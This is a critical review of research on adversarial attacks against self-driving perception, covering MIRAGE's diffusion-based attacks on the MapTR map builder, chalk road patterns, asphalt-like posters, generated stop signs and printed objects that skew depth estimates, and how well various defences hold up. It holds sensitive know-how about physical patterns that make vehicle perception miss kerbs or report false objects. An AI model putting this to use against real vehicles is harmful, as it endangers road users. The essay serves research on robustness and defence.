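Wang and colleagues ran MapTR on 6,008 nuScenes samples, each a set of six camera images from one moment. It missed at least one road boundary or lane divider in 5,860 samples (97.5%) and missed an average of 2.60 boundaries per sample.

A fairly ordinary error rate per line would produce a figure as high as 97.5%. If a street has ten lines and MapTR finds each with a probability of 70%, independently of the others, it misses at least one in 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, of cases. Wang and colleagues also point out that most of the misses are slightly shortened lines that make no difference to the planner.

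To find errors that do affect the planner, they ran it on 150 of the worst samples. MapTR mostly missed lines in 50 of these, mostly invented them in another 50, and did both in the remaining 50. The planner left the road in 24% of the samples with missed lines and 28% of those with both errors. The paper gives no figure for the samples with invented lines.

With 50 samples per group, 28% is 14 cases, and the margin of error is roughly 12 points either way. Samples in nuScenes are half a second apart, so several of the 14 could show the same street.

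Wang and colleagues describe these rates as smaller than MIRAGE's but "on a similar order". However, MIRAGE's 52% off-road rate for removal comes from randomly chosen scenes, while the natural rates come from the worst 2.5% of samples. The two groups contain 26 off-road cases, or 0.4% of all 6,008 samples. The paper reports no planner results for the other samples, so 0.4% is a minimum and the natural rate in ordinary driving is unknown.

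The comparison may also mix the paper's two definitions of "off-road". The natural rates presumably use the annotated road, since the other definition ignores any kerb that MapTR missed, but the rates under attack may use that other definition.

These results support the claim that MapTR makes dangerous errors without an attacker, but they do not show that MIRAGE finds the conditions that cause those errors. MapTR may miss a kerb in a photograph because the kerb is far away or hidden by a parked van, whereas MIRAGE's search changes how the scene looks. Wang and colleagues write that the attack pushes MapTR further along an "existing failure axis", but they did not sort the natural failures by cause. One could test the claim by photographing the same kerbs with and without a shadow and comparing how often MapTR misses them.

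Their own road footage comes closer to such a test. They recorded about 20 minutes of urban and suburban driving in sun, cloud and strong shadow, on wet roads and through tunnels. At two frames per second, this gives roughly 2,400 moments. They picked out frames in which MapTR was clearly wrong and found missing boundaries near strong shadows and false detections on unusual surfaces.

The paper does not report how many such frames there were or how often MapTR mapped a shadowed street correctly. If half the footage contained shadows, about half the errors would occur near shadows even if shadows had no effect. The footage shows that similar errors occur outside nuScenes, but not how often or why.

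### Familiar and unfamiliar streets

Error counts on nuScenes may understate how many errors a car would make in a new city. The dataset's standard split divides training and test data by recording rather than by location, so models are often tested on streets that also appear in their training data. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that about 85% of the split overlaps in this way.

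*Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) measured the effect by training mapping models on one set of places and testing them on another. The mean AP of MapTRv2, the successor to MapTR, fell from 72.7% to 26.2%. The models tested on nuScenes lost more than 35 points on average. The paper concludes that the models partly learn to recognise places and recall their maps.

Poh and colleagues found more direct signs of this with driving models that also predict a map. They trained each model once on the usual split of the NAVSIM dataset and once on a split that keeps test locations out of the training data. They compared the two versions on the same 7,941 samples, none of which were in either version's training data.

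The table shows how well DiffusionDrive mapped lane centre lines, measured by IoU. "Hidden" means outside every camera image or behind an obstacle.

| Training split | Visible lines | Hidden lines |
|---|---|---|
| Usual split, familiar places | 0.324 | 0.354 |
| Geographic split, new places | 0.129 | 0.097 |

In familiar places, the model mapped hidden lines at least as well as visible ones, which is hard to explain without memory. In new places, it mapped both badly. The version without this memory also drove worse, scoring 6.1 points lower on NAVSIM's 100-point driving scale, mostly because it left the road or came too close to other objects.

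If MapTR has also memorised some kerbs, its errors on nuScenes understate its errors elsewhere. Memorisation is also another possible explanation for MIRAGE's removals. If a changed façade stops MapTR from recognising the street, a kerb could disappear from the map even though it is as clear in the image as before. Nobody has tested this, but a simple test would be to run the search on a model trained in other places.

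It also offers another explanation for the errors in the 20 minutes of footage. MapTR was processing new streets through an unfamiliar camera, and either the streets or the camera could have caused errors that Wang and colleagues associate with shadows.

### Two chalk patterns on a closed road

Wang and colleagues ran the physical test on an empty road owned by their university. A Tesla Model 3 carried a 360-degree camera along the road, and MapTR processed the footage afterwards. They did not test the Tesla's own driving software.

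The team recorded the unmarked road and ran MIRAGE on the recording, once for each goal. The guiding phrase was "patterns on the ground" rather than one about shadows or water. Two team members then copied the main patterns onto the road in chalk, matching their rough shape, position and extent but not trying to match their texture or colour. The car then recorded the road again.

| Goal | MapTR on MIRAGE's images | MapTR on the chalked road |
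|---|---|---|
| Removal | No map elements left | Central divider missing, both road boundaries still detected |
| Injection | A dense web of false boundaries | A false pedestrian crossing around the car and a fragment of a false boundary on the right |

Wang and colleagues stress that the errors go in the intended direction. But the removal pattern removed no road boundaries, which are what the paper's main measure counts. A missing divider could still matter, since dividers may separate the car from oncoming traffic. The injection pattern mainly produced a crossing, and they list no penalty for crossings in the planner used in their other experiments. They did not report running the planner on the chalk maps.

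The test covers one site and one pattern per goal. It also lacks a second recording of the unmarked road, which would have taken little extra work and shown how much MapTR's map varies from one pass to the next. Since MapTR misses at least one line in almost every unaltered sample, the disappearance of a single divider is weak evidence that the chalk had an effect. The paper is also inconsistent about the light, first placing both recordings in the same lighting window and later mentioning that the time of day differed.

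Wang and colleagues also did not compare their copy with an arbitrary chalk pattern of about the same size. Chalk marks on asphalt look somewhat like painted road markings, so MapTR might report a false crossing for many kinds of scribble. They take the success of such a rough copy as evidence that the weakness persists even when the pattern is reproduced inaccurately, but the copy would probably also succeed if the details of the pattern did not matter at all.

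They call the test a "proof of concept" rather than a rigorous measurement, and leave a controlled study with several scenes to future work. That description fits the evidence better than their conclusion that the test shows failures found on a computer also occur on real roads.

Lou and colleagues did include such a comparison when they tested their roadside flashlight. On an asymmetric road, the mapping model drew the correct map without the light, a mildly distorted map with the light at a random position, and a completely straight road with the light at the position their method chose. On a symmetric road, the map stayed correct in all three conditions. The comparison covered only one road of each type, but it separates the effect of the chosen position from the effect of having a bright light beside the road.

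### Stop signs that people do not recognise

Some generated images mislead perception systems without any search. In *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, Sato, Yue and colleagues (2024) prompted image generators with phrases such as "blue stop sign" or "square stop sign" to produce stop signs that lack the features people rely on. Object detectors often still reported a stop sign. The researchers call this the natural denoising diffusion attack.

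The table shows the results for the generator DeepFloyd IF. The detection rates are averages over five detectors, with 50 images per prompt. The last column shows how often people answered yes when asked whether the image contained a stop sign.

| Feature changed by the prompt | Detectors (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 56 |
| Shape | 66 | 19 |
| Colour | 88 | 11 |
| Text | 88 | 7 |
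| Pattern | 82 | 25 |
| All four | 32 | 8 |

Sato and colleagues conclude from the row for text that the attack works in 88% of cases and goes unnoticed by 93% of people. The second figure is too high. The 82 participants recognised a stop sign in only 65% of answers about real photographs, so some of the 93% would probably have missed a real one. The participants also judged only three images per prompt, all of which had already fooled at least one detector. Even so, a fall from 56% to 7% is large, and the same change barely affected the detectors.

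For the physical test, Sato and colleagues printed 11 images on ordinary paper and showed them to the cameras of a Tesla Model 3. The car's display showed a stop sign for 8 of them (73%). Unlike the chalk test, this test used a commercial perception system whose weights the researchers could not access.

Sato and colleagues chose the 11 images because detectors reported them with high confidence, so the 73% rate doesn't apply to generated images in general. With so few images, even the rate for images chosen this way could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 94%. The effect was also less reliable at other distances, and they doubt that it is an immediate threat to a fast-moving car.

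Sato and colleagues' explanation for the effect is relevant to MIRAGE. They suspect that diffusion models add patterns that mean nothing to people but that a network associates with a class of object. To test this, they trained one classifier on pictures processed to remove most such patterns and another on ordinary pictures. When the prompt changed all four features, accuracy fell by 31 points for the first classifier and by 15 for the second, apparently because the second still used patterns that the first had not learned. They do not regard this as proof that the patterns cause the effect.

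If they are right, some of these patterns still work after being printed and photographed. An attack that succeeds in the physical world would then not prove that the failure comes from something a person could name, such as a shadow.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) adds optimisation to this approach. Its method, DiffSign, combines a text-to-image diffusion model with a CLIP-based loss. DiffSign's average success rate was 83.3% in physical tests that varied the angle, distance and lighting. It reached 97% with two types of sign against the commercial sign-recognition systems of two car brands. Optimisation therefore seems to make generated images work under more varied conditions, although both studies concern signs rather than road layout.

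### Posters that look like asphalt

*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents AdvRoad, a more direct parallel to MIRAGE's changed road surfaces. AdvRoad produces posters that look like asphalt but make a detector report a vehicle where there is none. The researchers trained its generator, a generative adversarial network rather than a diffusion model, on more than 2,000 drone photos of road surfaces. As in MIRAGE, a search then adjusts the latent code within a limit while the generator's weights stay fixed.

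In digital tests, the researchers inserted posters of 2 by 4 metres into nuScenes images, 7 to 10 metres from the car, and counted a success if the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre. The detector BEVDet reported false objects in 1.5% of cases without a poster, 8.0% with a random poster, 30.4% with a picture of a real vehicle and 62.6% with AdvRoad. The low rate with a random poster indicates that most of AdvRoad's effect does not come from just covering part of the road. Across six versions of three detectors, AdvRoad succeeded in 37% to 63% of cases.

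For the physical test, they trained a detector for their own camera and printed one poster on banner fabric.

| Condition | Successes | Attempts | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight | 170 | 344 | 49.4 |
| Partly covered | 92 | 210 | 43.8 |
| Wrinkled | 103 | 256 | 40.2 |
| Shade | 78 | 276 | 28.3 |
| Indoors | 57 | 292 | 19.5 |

This is much stronger evidence than the chalk test that a texture resembling a road can cause a false detection in the physical world. But the success rate was 21 points lower in shade than in sunlight, even though training had included random changes in brightness and contrast. Wrinkles and partial covering had less effect.

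The 1,378 attempts are probably video frames, and neighbouring frames may be nearly identical, so they provide less independent evidence than 1,378 separate trials would. The researchers did not report physical results for a random poster or an empty road. Their digital tests accept any detection with a confidence above 0.1, compared with 0.3 in the MIRAGE experiments, so some of the false vehicles might not pass a stricter threshold. The researchers also measured the poster's resemblance to the road with an automatic similarity score instead of asking people.

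### Printed objects that change estimated distances

Depth estimation is the perception task of predicting how far away things are. *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model to paint an ordinary-looking object into a street scene. The gradient of the depth model under attack steers the denoising so that the new object changes the estimated distance of something else, such as a pedestrian.

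The shift is the average change in estimated distance, as a share of the original estimate. A shift of 0.42 means that a pedestrian first estimated to be 20 metres away now appears to be 28.4 metres away, so a car might brake too late.

The physical test targeted MonoDepth2. The researchers printed one generated object for each of three scenes and recorded it with a camera on a test vehicle.

| Target | Generated object | Shift on the computer | Shift on the road |
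|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist | Manhole cover | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Pedestrian | Traffic cone | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Vehicle | Pile of fallen leaves | 0.14 | 0.11 |

Between 76% and 86% of the digital effect remained. Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to inaccurate colours, small placement errors, and changes in light and exposure. The three scenes may have been unusually favourable, since their average digital shift was 0.30, compared with 0.17 for a single object across 459 scenes from the KITTI driving dataset. The paper does not report repeated recordings or how much the shift varied with distance.

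Their digital tests include the control that MIRAGE lacks. When the diffusion model painted in objects without guidance from the victim model, the average shift in estimated distance was 0.00 for one object and −0.04 for four. With guidance, it was 0.17 and 0.59, so the guidance caused nearly all of the change. The physical test has no such control. Testing a printed picture of an ordinary traffic cone in the same place would have shown how much of the 0.42 came from the generated design and how much from putting a flat picture of a cone beside a pedestrian.

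## Do existing defences remove the effect?

All the defences that Wang and colleagues tested clean the camera images before MapTR processes them. They restored 54% to 81% of the boundaries that pixel PGD had removed, but only 19% to 36% of those that MIRAGE had removed. Other defences retrain the victim model or compare its map with data from a second sensor, and most of the evidence for these comes from other researchers.

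### Three ways to clean an image

JPEG compression splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 patterns, ranging from an even tone to a fine checkerboard. It then divides each pattern's strength by a fixed number and rounds the result. At quality 75, the setting in the MIRAGE test, the standard divisor is 8 for a block's average brightness and 50 for the finest pattern. If the average brightness has a strength of 24, it is stored as 3 and returns to 24 when a program opens the file. If the finest pattern has the same strength, the result is 0.48, which rounds to 0, so the pattern disappears.

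A median filter replaces each pixel's value with the median of the window around it, here 3 by 3 pixels. If one pixel of asphalt has a value of 160 and its eight neighbours are close to 100, its new value is about 100. A bright line one pixel wide disappears because it fills only three of the nine pixels in any window, but a shadow many pixels wide stays almost unchanged.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to the whole image and then removes it with a diffusion model. The noise masks the attacker's signal, and the denoiser fills in typical detail. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) describes why the amount of noise is hard to choose, because too little leaves the attack in place and too much erases the content of the scene. In a street scene, enough noise to remove the attack may well also erase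 a worn lane line.

These methods help only if the attacker's signal is finer, more local or less natural than the scene, and a shadow is none of these. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* also reports two limitations of DiffPure, which is too slow for real-time tasks and cannot defend against colour-related corruptions. The second limitation matters here because a wet road differs from a dry one largely in colour and brightness.

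### How many boundaries come back

The table shows how many boundaries per scene each attack removed and how many each defence restored. The percentages are shares of the loss.

| Attack | Boundaries lost | Restored by JPEG | Restored by median filter | Restored by DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel PGD | 5.86 | 3.17 (54%) | 4.73 (81%) | 4.71 (80%) |
| Patch | 1.56 | 1.03 (66%) | 1.35 (87%) | 1.31 (84%) |
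| MIRAGE | 4.70 | 0.91 (19%) | 1.68 (36%) | 1.53 (33%) |

MapTR detected 8.14 boundaries per scene in the original images and 3.44 under MIRAGE, a loss of 4.70. With a median filter it detected 5.12, a gain of 1.68, or 36% of the loss.

PGD is the stronger attack on unfiltered images, but MIRAGE is stronger after any of the filters. With the median filter, MIRAGE still leaves 3.02 boundaries per scene missing, compared with 1.13 for PGD.

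For injection, MIRAGE raised the boundary count from 8.97 to 10.89, an increase of 1.92. JPEG compression removed only 0.13 of that increase and the median filter removed 0.60, but DiffPure removed 1.47, or 77%. Wang and colleagues report 78% removed and 24% remaining, which adds up to more than 100% because they divide by 1.88, the increase from their other starting count of 9.01.

The comparison does not report results for unaltered scenes under each defence. If a filter alone made MapTR miss one boundary per scene, the count would stay below 8.14 even if the filter removed the attack completely. The patched images from the injection test can serve as a substitute, because the patch hardly changed MapTR's maps. The count there was 8.91 before filtering and between 8.94 and 8.97 afterwards, so the defences seem to do little harm to ordinary images on average. However, real boundaries lost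 in some scenes could be offset in the average by false ones gained in others. In the PGD injection test, the median filter raised the count to 9.20, which is more than MapTR detected in the original images.

Omitting results for G(z0), the rendering without a shift, is more serious. No filter can restore detail that the generator lost when it redrew the scene, so some of MIRAGE's resistance to filtering may not come from the search. Running the defences on G(z0) as well would show how much.

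### The attack has already passed through a similar process

MIRAGE renders each variant by adding noise to a latent code and removing it, which is nearly what DiffPure does to its input. Every candidate in the search goes through this step before it reaches MapTR, so the search favours shifts that still have an effect afterwards. DiffPure then repeats a similar step, which should change little. This would explain the low recovery under DiffPure even if shadows and realism played no part.

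The removal results fit this explanation only partly. DiffPure restored far less of the performance lost to MIRAGE than of that lost to PGD, as expected, because PGD's search included no diffusion pass. But JPEG compression and the median filter also restored little of the loss from MIRAGE, and neither resembles the renderer. The coarseness of MIRAGE's changes may explain this better. Each position in the latent code represents a block of 8 by 8 pixels, so a shift in the code tends to alter broad areas, while the median filter's window is only three pixels wide. Broad changes would survive the filter whether or not they looked realistic.

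The explanation fits injection less well, because DiffPure removed most of the added boundaries even though the injected scenes came from the same renderer. Wang and colleagues suggest that purification smooths away the synthesised features that resemble boundaries but leaves the shadow and texture cues that cause missed boundaries. That may be true, but it does not explain why the synthesised features would be more fragile than those cues.

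One possible reason is that MIRAGE keeps the same noise array for all 30 rounds, while a purifier draws its own. A false boundary needs a continuous line in one particular place, and that line may depend on the exact array used in the search. To remove a boundary, the attack only has to weaken the evidence for a kerb, which many disturbances can do.

The false boundaries may also have confidences barely above the detection threshold of 0.3, so a slight drop would remove them. Or the denoiser may replace a line straight across the lane with plain asphalt because real streets rarely contain such a line. A purifier should leave a natural scene mostly unchanged, so this would mean the injected scenes lie further from the manifold than the paper's argument requires.

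These explanations are easy to test. A researcher could run the finished images through MIRAGE's own generator again, at the same strength but with new noise. If the false boundaries vanish, they depended on the original noise array. Comparing MapTR's confidence scores before and after DiffPure would show whether the detections were marginal. The paper reports neither result and does not state which diffusion model or how much noise the DiffPure test used.

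### Is the gap categorical?

Wang and colleagues conclude that there is a "categorical" gap in current defences, because every defence they tested relies on statistical anomalies that MIRAGE's images lack. But their figures show a difference of degree, since JPEG compression leaves 46% of PGD's loss in place and DiffPure removes most of MIRAGE's injected boundaries. They are right that no single method they tested deals with both removal and injection, but they did not test combinations.

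The PGD baseline in the MIRAGE comparison was also weaker than it could have been, because PGD optimised its noise without the filters, whereas MIRAGE's search ran through something very similar to a purifier. In an adaptive attack, an attacker who expects a filter includes it in the search and computes gradients through it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* evaluated DiffPure against adaptive attacks, with gradients through the entire purification. Diff-PGD, which adds a noise-and-denoise pass to every round of PGD, would have been a fairer baseline for the DiffPure test.

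The table covers a narrow range of defences. MapTR was not retrained, and it received no data from a second sensor. The description of the released code mentions a pipeline for six families of defences, but the paper reports only three. The results show that three common ways of cleaning images are not enough against MIRAGE, but they don't show whether other defences would also fail.

### Training on generated variants

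If MIRAGE's failures lie on the manifold, better training should reduce them. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) made the general argument in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, using small images of letters, clothes and faces. They shifted latent codes within a limit until a classifier failed, much as MIRAGE does but without adding noise. They also used PGD to attack the pixels of the same kinds of image.

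Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images and ran latent and pixel attacks on each. With more training data, the classifiers made fewer errors on new, unaltered images, and latent attacks succeeded less often. The success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed. They concluded that robustness on the manifold is essentially generalisation, meaning the ability to handle ordinary inputs absent from the training data.

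For map construction, this implies that a version of MapTR trained on many more streets should resist MIRAGE better but should resist pixel PGD no better. Wang and colleagues did not compare differently trained versions, so this prediction is untested. If more data made no difference to MIRAGE's success, that would suggest that the generator's artifacts cause MapTR's failures.

Stutz and colleagues also trained on the failures directly. For each training image, their program looked for the latent shift that caused the largest error and then trained the classifier on the result. In symbols, it looked for weights w that solve

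min over w of Σ max over ‖d‖ ≤ ε of L(f(D(z + d); w), y)

where z is an image's latent code, d the shift, D the decoder, f the classifier, y the correct label and L the error. With artificial letters, whose manifold they knew exactly, this clearly improved accuracy on new images, especially when training images were few. With learned generators, the benefit depended on how well the generator matched the data. It was still significant for handwritten characters but faded for pictures of clothes.

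They recovered the benefit by searching for the worst case among known harmless changes, such as small rotations, instead of using the generator. A developer of mapping systems could do something similar by calculating where a wall or tree would cast a shadow and darkening those pixels. This search would cover fewer conditions than MIRAGE's, but it would not move the kerb.

Baresi and colleagues retrained their four lane-keeping systems for up to 50 more epochs (passes through the training data) on a mixture of original and diffusion-edited images. They then tested the systems under the simulator's own conditions, such as rain and fog. Failures fell by 35.2% on average, and by 81.7% in fog.

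The improvement carried over to images from a different renderer, which is encouraging because it means the systems did not merely adapt to the diffusion models' quirks. But the simulator's conditions had caused only 31 failures before retraining, so a fall of about a third means roughly 11 fewer failures. Baresi and colleagues do not report a control with the same extra training on original images alone. They also did not search for new failures after retraining, so we don't know whether the systems would resist an attack. They retrained only lane-keeping systems, so we don't know whether retraining would help a mapping network.

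Applying the method of Stutz and colleagues to MIRAGE would take a lot of computation. Each search takes 8 minutes on two GPUs, so searching once for each of the roughly 28,000 samples in the nuScenes training set would take about 156 days. Full adversarial training would take longer because it repeats the searches as the weights change. A developer could instead retrain on the failures from perhaps a thousand scenes, which would take less than six days to find.

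Wrong labels are a bigger danger than cost. If an injected variant shows something that people would also recognise as a kerb but is labelled as clear road, training on it teaches MapTR to ignore kerbs. If a removal variant has lost its kerb but keeps the original label, MapTR learns to report boundaries that aren't visible in the image. A developer would have to filter out such images before training, using human annotators or a reliable validator.

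There may also be a cost in ordinary accuracy, as there was when Wong and Kolter trained a network on worst-case lighting.

### A guarantee along a single direction

Retraining can remove the failures that a search has found, but a longer search may find others. Certification aims for a proof that no image in a defined set changes the network's answer. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, define such a set with a generator. Their system, GCert, starts from an image's latent code z and moves it in one direction s that corresponds to a nameable change. The set is

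{ G(z + δ · s) : 0 ≤ δ ≤ δ_max }

where G is the generator and δ the size of the change. The codes form a straight line from the original to the most heavily changed version. For weather, Yuan and colleagues use a separate generator for each condition, with an extra input that sets how strong the effect is.

The proof relies on every layer of the network only adding, multiplying by fixed weights and replacing negative numbers with zero. In such a network, a straight line of inputs produces a chain of straight pieces at the output, so a program can calculate where the pieces meet and only has to check the ends of each one.

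Suppose a network's score for the correct answer is 2 in dry weather, falls linearly to 1 at 40% of the full rain effect, and then linearly to −1 at 100%. The network answers correctly while the score is positive. The score reaches zero at 70%, so the network is provably correct for every amount of rain below that. A certificate can also state the share of the range from dry to full rain in which the network is correct, here 70%.

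The certificate covers rain only if the line contains every degree of rain up to the maximum and no other changes. Yuan and colleagues look for independent directions by analysing how the generator's output responds to small shifts. They also retrain the generator so that images change gradually along a line. They checked 10,000 intermediate images for each kind of geometric change, such as rotation, and all fell within the expected range. They had no comparable ground truth for weather, so the evidence for weather is mainly examples.

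The guarantee covers the images the generator produces, and applies to real rain only to the extent that those images resemble it. Yuan and colleagues state that GCert cannot certify changes absent from the generator's training data. They suggest training the generator further on any condition that concerns the user, but this helps only with conditions someone has anticipated.

Certifying MIRAGE's latent neighbourhood would be far harder. The neighbourhood has 127,200 dimensions, and a line through it covers only one kind of change. A proof for darker shadows would not cover a shadow of another shape or one on wet asphalt. Yuan and colleagues used driving images of 256 by 128 pixels, and they write that face images of 256 by 256 pixels were already too large for current certification methods. MapTR's six images together have about 31 times as many pixels as one such face image. MIRAGE's denoiser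 also contains operations that bend a straight line into a curve. For generators of that kind, GCert has to use approximations that may fail to certify a network even when it is safe.

### Checking the map against other evidence

Wang and colleagues proposed three further checks but did not test any of them. A system could check whether shadows match the sun's position, whether the map stays consistent from one frame to the next, and whether lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, detects the same boundaries.

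A perception system could check shadows against the sun's position, which follows from the date, time and location. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, a 5-metre pole casts a shadow about 8.7 metres long, pointing away from the sun. A shadow that points in another direction, or has nothing to cast it, would be suspicious. But the object casting it may be outside the camera's view, and this method does not help with wet asphalt. The check could expose an attacker who fakes a shadow with a projector, but it accepts genuine shadows, so it would not prevent MapTR from missing a kerb in the ordinary shade of a building.

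A check over time would use the car's movement to predict where a boundary should appear next. At 50 km/h, a boundary 20 metres ahead should be about 13 metres ahead half a second later. The system could reject a boundary that appears in only one frame, and keep a kerb on the map when it briefly disappears. This should help against MIRAGE's digital images, since the search optimises a single moment. Marks on a real road are harder to catch because they stay in place and the error may persist from frame to frame. The recordings of the chalked road could provide a first test, because the car filmed the road while driving along it, but the paper shows only individual maps.

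Lidar supplies its own light, so shadows don't affect its measurements. It can detect a kerb by its height, but it can detect painted dividers, which are flat, only by how strongly they reflect the laser. Water can weaken the reflection from asphalt, so a wet road may affect both lidar and cameras.

*Is Your HD Map Constructor Reliable under Sensor Corruptions?* (2024) presents MapBench, a benchmark for map construction models that use cameras, lidar or both. It applies 16 types of corruption to nuScenes data, including external conditions and sensor failures, each at three levels of severity. It also includes 13 combinations of corruptions that affect the cameras, the lidar or both. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) also uses 13 combinations and reports that its own model, RoboMap, is more robust across a range of sensor failures. Both papers apply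 corruptions from a fixed list and do not search for the change that harms a particular model most, so a model could do well on these tests and still fail on a shadow that MIRAGE selects.

Tests of complete driving systems suggest that adding lidar to a network is not enough to remove the effect. AFM usually made TransFuser fail by altering only its camera images, even though TransFuser also uses lidar. InterFuser, which combines the same two sensors, had new collisions when Baresi and colleagues edited only its camera images.

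Both systems merge camera and lidar data inside one network, which may learn to rely mainly on the cameras. A separate check would build one map from the cameras and another from lidar, and slow the car when the maps disagree about a kerb. If the maps often disagreed on ordinary roads, the false alarms would make the car hard to use. The nuScenes dataset includes lidar scans that match the camera images MIRAGE attacked. Researchers could pair the existing adversarial images with those scans to test both a merged network and a separate check without recording new data.

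## What can a learned manifold not show?

Wang and colleagues describe MIRAGE's images as legitimate samples from the generator's learned distribution of driving scenes. They use this claim to explain why filters fail and to argue that the same errors threaten cars on real roads. But a generator can also render images that no camera would record. Even if every image were realistic, a search would find only individual failures, which are easy to overinterpret.

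### The decoder can render unnatural images

Every MIRAGE image passes through a denoiser, which should keep it natural, and then through a decoder. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, leave out the denoiser. Their attack on image classifiers, LTA, uses only the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the model behind MagicDrive. It encodes a photograph of 256 by 256 pixels as 4,096 numbers, changes these numbers and decodes the result. Over 150 rounds, the search lowers the loss

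L(z) = −mean(ℓ(f(t(D(z))), y)) + 10 · mean(max(0, |D(z) − x| − 16/255))

Here z is the latent code, D the decoder, x the photograph, f the classifier, y the correct label and ℓ the classification error. The first mean is over four random resizes and crops t per round, so that the attack does not depend on one image size. The second term penalizes pixel changes above 16/255. Every ten rounds, the program slightly blurs the change to the latent code to suppress artifacts.

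The table shows the average success rate against nine classifiers when the search uses the gradients of only one of them, ResNet-50.

| Version | Success (%) | PSNR (dB) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding and decoding only | 10.2 | 26.0 | 34.6 |
| Optimised code | 96.8 | 19.9 | 122.1 |
| Optimised code with blurring | 82.0 | 23.0 | 85.0 |
| Complete LTA | 89.9 | 22.3 | 96.9 |
| DiffAttack | 51.1 | 23.3 | 49.0 |

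The first row is the kind of control that MIRAGE lacks. Compression alone rarely fools the classifiers, so the search must cause most of the failures. The search also makes the images much less natural, as the rise in FID shows. The pixel penalty does little to prevent this. If no pixel had changed by more than 16/255, the PSNR would be at least 24 dB, but the complete method averages 22.3 dB.

Shaar and colleagues also asked eight people whether individual images were original or modified. They judged 91.5% of the untouched photographs to be original, but only 19.0% of LTA's images. The study is small, but the gap is large enough to show that a decoder trained on natural pictures can produce images that look altered.

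The best argument for MIRAGE is that denoising improves realism. DiffAttack includes denoising, and the same participants accepted 57.0% of its images. Its pixel changes were about as large as LTA's, but its FID was only half LTA's. However, DiffAttack fooled far fewer classifiers, so some of its realism may come from being a weaker attack. Unlike LTA, MIRAGE also limits how far each entry in the code can shift.

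LTA also weakens the argument that MIRAGE must be realistic because it survives filtering. After DiffPure cleaned the images, LTA still succeeded in 63.9% of cases, compared with 35.5% for DiffAttack. Yet LTA's search includes no diffusion step, and most of its images look modified to people. Shaar and colleagues attribute its resistance to broad, smooth changes, which are hard to separate from the picture's content, and the same explanation could apply to MIRAGE.

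We therefore do not know how much MIRAGE's results depend on its diffusion model. Researchers could test this by repeating the search without the six denoising steps, decoding the shifted code directly and keeping the limit of 0.5. If MapTR lost as many boundaries and judges found the images just as realistic, the denoiser would have contributed little.

### Errors can accumulate during denoising

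A denoiser works reliably only on inputs that resemble the noisy codes in its training data. Many attacks, including MIRAGE, shift the code once and then run the denoising steps. *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the resulting errors build up from step to step and carry the image off the manifold.

They compared the denoiser's noise estimates for an unaltered code and an attacked one. At each step they computed the inner product of the two estimates (the sum of the products of corresponding entries), which is high when the estimates agree. They report a "drastic and accumulating deviation" for attacks that shift the code once, with the largest effect at the last step. Their evidence is a graph, and they give no figures in the text for the size of the deviation.

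This measure does not directly show that an image has left the manifold. Even a convincing wet road needs different noise estimates from a dry one, so any visible change requires some deviation. The inner product depends on the size of the estimates as well as their direction. The deviation between two real photographs of the same street in different weather would be a useful reference.

Their own attack, HAM, pushes the code at every denoising step, which could make the accumulation worse. After each push, a correction called dynamic manifold alignment therefore restores the mean and standard deviation of each channel (one of the four layers of the code) to those of the unaltered code at that step:

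z′ = μ* + σ* · (z − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation after the push, and μ* and σ* are those of the unaltered code. If a push moves a channel's mean from 0.10 to 0.25 and its standard deviation from 0.90 to 1.00, an entry of 1.25 becomes 0.10 + 0.90 × (1.25 − 0.25) / 1.00 = 1.00.

The correction takes little compute but is weak. It fixes only the mean and spread of each channel, eight numbers per image, and does not constrain how the thousands of entries are arranged. An unnatural pattern with the right mean and spread therefore passes unchanged. The correction would also partly undo a realistic change that darkens the whole scene, such as dusk.

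The measured benefit of the alignment also seems small. With ResNet-50 as the source of gradients, HAM's multi-step attack had an FID of 69.7 when guided by a text prompt and 62.9 when guided by the generator's own self-attention instead. The complete method, which adds the alignment and a change to the gradient, had an FID of 61.9 in the main results, compared with 57.8 for untouched photographs. If the settings were the same, these two additions together lowered the FID by only 1.0. The separate effect of the alignment appears only in a graph.

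*Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* claims that its method, HAM, improves FID by 1.0 to 1.2 over earlier methods. Compared with DiffAttack, this holds for three of the four source classifiers. With the fourth, Inception-v3, HAM had a worse FID than DiffAttack (64.7 against 62.2), although it fooled many more classifiers.

The paper gives a theoretical argument in favour of MIRAGE, which computes its gradient through the denoising steps. Under certain assumptions, such a gradient points mostly along the manifold, because the denoiser suppresses other directions. But both methods then keep only the sign of each entry, which can change the gradient's direction considerably. In two dimensions, a gradient of (1, 0.1) becomes (1, 1), a turn of about 39 degrees.

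MIRAGE runs only six denoising steps, so errors have less time to accumulate than in attacks that redraw more of the image. It is still unknown whether these errors matter, because Wang and colleagues report no measure of drift.

### Some roads and weather are missing from the training data

MagicDrive learned to render streets from the nuScenes dataset. *nuScenes* (2019) describes the dataset as 5.5 hours of driving in Boston and Singapore, including rain and night. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) counts three weather conditions and two times of day in it, and recommends better coverage of rare cases such as accidents. The three weather conditions are presumably sun, cloud and rain, which leaves out snow, ice and dense fog. Two coastal cities also don't cover mountain passes, desert highways or the road markings of most other countries.

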